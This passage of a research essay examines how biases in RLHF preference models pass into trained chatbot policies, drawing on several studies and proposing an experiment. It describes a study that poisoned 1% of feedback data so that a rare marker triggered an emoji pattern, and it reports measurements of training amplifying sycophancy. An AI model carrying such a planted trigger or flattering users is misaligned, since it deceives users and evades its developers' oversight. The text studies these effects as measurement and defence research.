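Some of the shifts described as "little" were noticeable. Training on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change. The effect also depended on the algorithm; DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of replies without a separate preference model, raised the probability of support on climate change by only 0.01 and of opposition by 0.10.

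Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) put a rare marker in some of the training documents and biased the feedback towards replies with a distinctive pattern, such as a run of emoji, whenever the marker appeared. The altered examples made up 1% of the data. The researchers checked whether the marker made the pattern more probable in the trained policies' replies about new documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the unaffected policies, this test identified 67% of the affected ones on one dataset and 60% on another.

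Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a preference model's biases. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' account of how training amplifies sycophancy, because a policy can become more sycophantic than it was before training and still be less sycophantic than the ideal solution. The planted preference was also unusually hard to learn, since it applied only when a rare marker was present. A preference for sociable replies would affect far more prompts. The size of such effects outside experiments is unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which uses the same formula to trace a bias from raters to the policy, says that the size of this bias in actual systems "remains to be measured".

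### Nine policies from nine preference models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether measurements of a preference model predict the quality of the policy trained with it. Their benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used it to generate 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine preference models scored the replies. For each model, the preferred reply to a prompt was the one with the highest score, and the rejected reply came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on each preference model's pairs.

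Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting policy. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting policy, but within the margin of error.

The best predictor of the policies' ratings was accuracy, the share of individual pairs in which the preference model agreed with a person's choice. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77. The match between the preference model's ranking of 20 chatbots and people's ranking had almost no predictive value. On difficult prompts, for example, the ranking by Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, but the model picked the preferred reply in only 56.6% of pairs, the lowest figure in LMArena's table. The policy trained with it received a rating of 1173.

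With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and subjects, so the best correlation is probably higher than it would be in a new experiment. The outcome was general popularity, which doesn't directly measure traits. Still, the result is a warning for questionnaires, because a trait score averages over items and hides the differences between them, much as a ranking of chatbots hides individual choices. A tester should keep the gap for each item and check whether it predicts the change in the policy's answer to that item.

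The choice of preference models also matters. *RewardBench 2* trained 17 preference models and then used them for RLHF. Across those 17, scores on five benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98, so if one benchmark predicted an outcome, the others would too. Frick and colleagues chose only strong models, and among these a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with a worse policy. A study of traits would need preference models whose trait scores vary independently of their general quality.

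### Value trade-offs during training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closer to measuring a trait. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Inside You Are Many Wolves*. The researchers gave policies short scenes in which, for example, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake. Each scene gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and the policy picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

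From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a policy gives to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing to have a particular balance of the two. They tracked the weights in eight training runs, which combined two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two algorithms (PPO and DPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative than training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF did, which fits UltraFeedback's emphasis on truthfulness and following instructions. Even so, Qwen generally remained more informative than Llama.

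The study can't establish that the starting policy matters more than the rewards. All the PPO runs used the same preference model, ArmoRM, so differences between datasets in those runs can't come from different reward scores. They may come from the fine-tuning on each dataset's chosen replies before preference training. Each stage also lasted only one pass over the data. Above all, Murthy and colleagues measured the policies, not ArmoRM, so nobody knows which remark about the cake ArmoRM would have scored highest.

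### One policy, two rewards

No published study appears to have given preference models a personality questionnaire and then looked for the same traits in policies trained on their scores. The closest is *BiasReducer*, in which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral preference model to make its scores depend less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They then trained two small policies with the original scores and with the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results, with lower numbers meaning less of the feature.

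| Policy | Rewards | Sycophancy | Unnecessary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| | Original | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| | Edited | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| | Original | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| | Edited | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the comparison is good evidence that changing the reward changed the behaviour. The edit also reduced unnecessary length when the researchers used the preference model for best-of-N selection, the same direction of change as in training. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the rates are low, the ratings come from a single language model, and the edit corrected several features at once, so correcting one may have caused the improvement in another.

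### A study that would settle the matter

The study should start every training run from the same policy, already fine-tuned on example conversations, because that fine-tuning can change a policy's opinions more than preference training does. It needs about 20 preference models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Some should be existing models, and the tester can train the others on comparisons that reward claiming to have the trait, displaying it, both or neither. Without this variety, the preference models that favour the claims may all favour the displays too, and the tester couldn't tell which preference affected the policy. The tester should report results for the existing models separately, because deliberately extreme preference models can make a correlation look stronger than it would be in practice.

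Before any training, the tester records each preference model's trait score, its gap on every item, and how much best-of-16 selection changes how often the starting policy's replies show the trait. The tester also records each preference model's accuracy on human choices, in order to compare models of similar quality.

The tester should then train all the policies with the same prompts and algorithm, standardise the reward scores, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Otherwise, a preference model with widely spread scores would change its policy more. Each run should be repeated with at least two random seeds, and a run with a preference model trained on shuffled labels shows how much the policy changes without useful feedback. The tester should measure often early in training, when Murthy and colleagues saw the largest changes.

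One set of runs should use only ordinary requests, to test whether the preference generalises. Another should add questions about the assistant's personality. For any questionnaire item used in training in the second set, the formula predicts that the log odds of "Yes" over "No" will change by the standardised gap divided by $\beta$. A smaller change would show how far real training falls short of that prediction.

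Afterwards, the tester measures self-description and behaviour separately. *More Than Just Style* (2026) did something similar with models trained towards a personality. Training towards "Feeling" answers on a personality questionnaire raised the share of those answers by about 9 to 20 percentage points in four models. The researchers used the questionnaire only to confirm that the training had worked, and examined behaviour with situational tasks. In the proposed study, people who don't know which preference model was involved would rate the policies' replies to new requests.

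For each trait, the correlation should be calculated across preference models, because a developer choosing between them needs to know how the policies trained with them will differ.

| Use of the questionnaire | Correlation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Predicting how an assistant will describe itself | Trait score with the change in self-description, after training on ordinary requests only |
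| Predicting how an assistant will behave | Trait score with the change in rated behaviour, among preference models of similar accuracy |
| Replacing best-of-N sampling | Trait score with the change in behaviour, at least about as high as the correlation for best-of-N |
| Adding to best-of-N sampling | Trait score with the part of the change in behaviour that best-of-N doesn't predict |
| Warning that an assistant will misdescribe itself | Standardised trait score minus the standardised best-of-N change, with the later mismatch between self-description and behaviour |

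Twenty preference models would be enough for a first answer to the two questions about prediction. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.82, which excludes zero but leaves the strength of the relationship uncertain. The tester would need more models to decide whether a questionnaire can replace best-of-N sampling, because that requires estimating the difference between two correlations. If the trait score predicts self-description only when training includes questions about personality, the questionnaire is useful only to developers who train on such questions.
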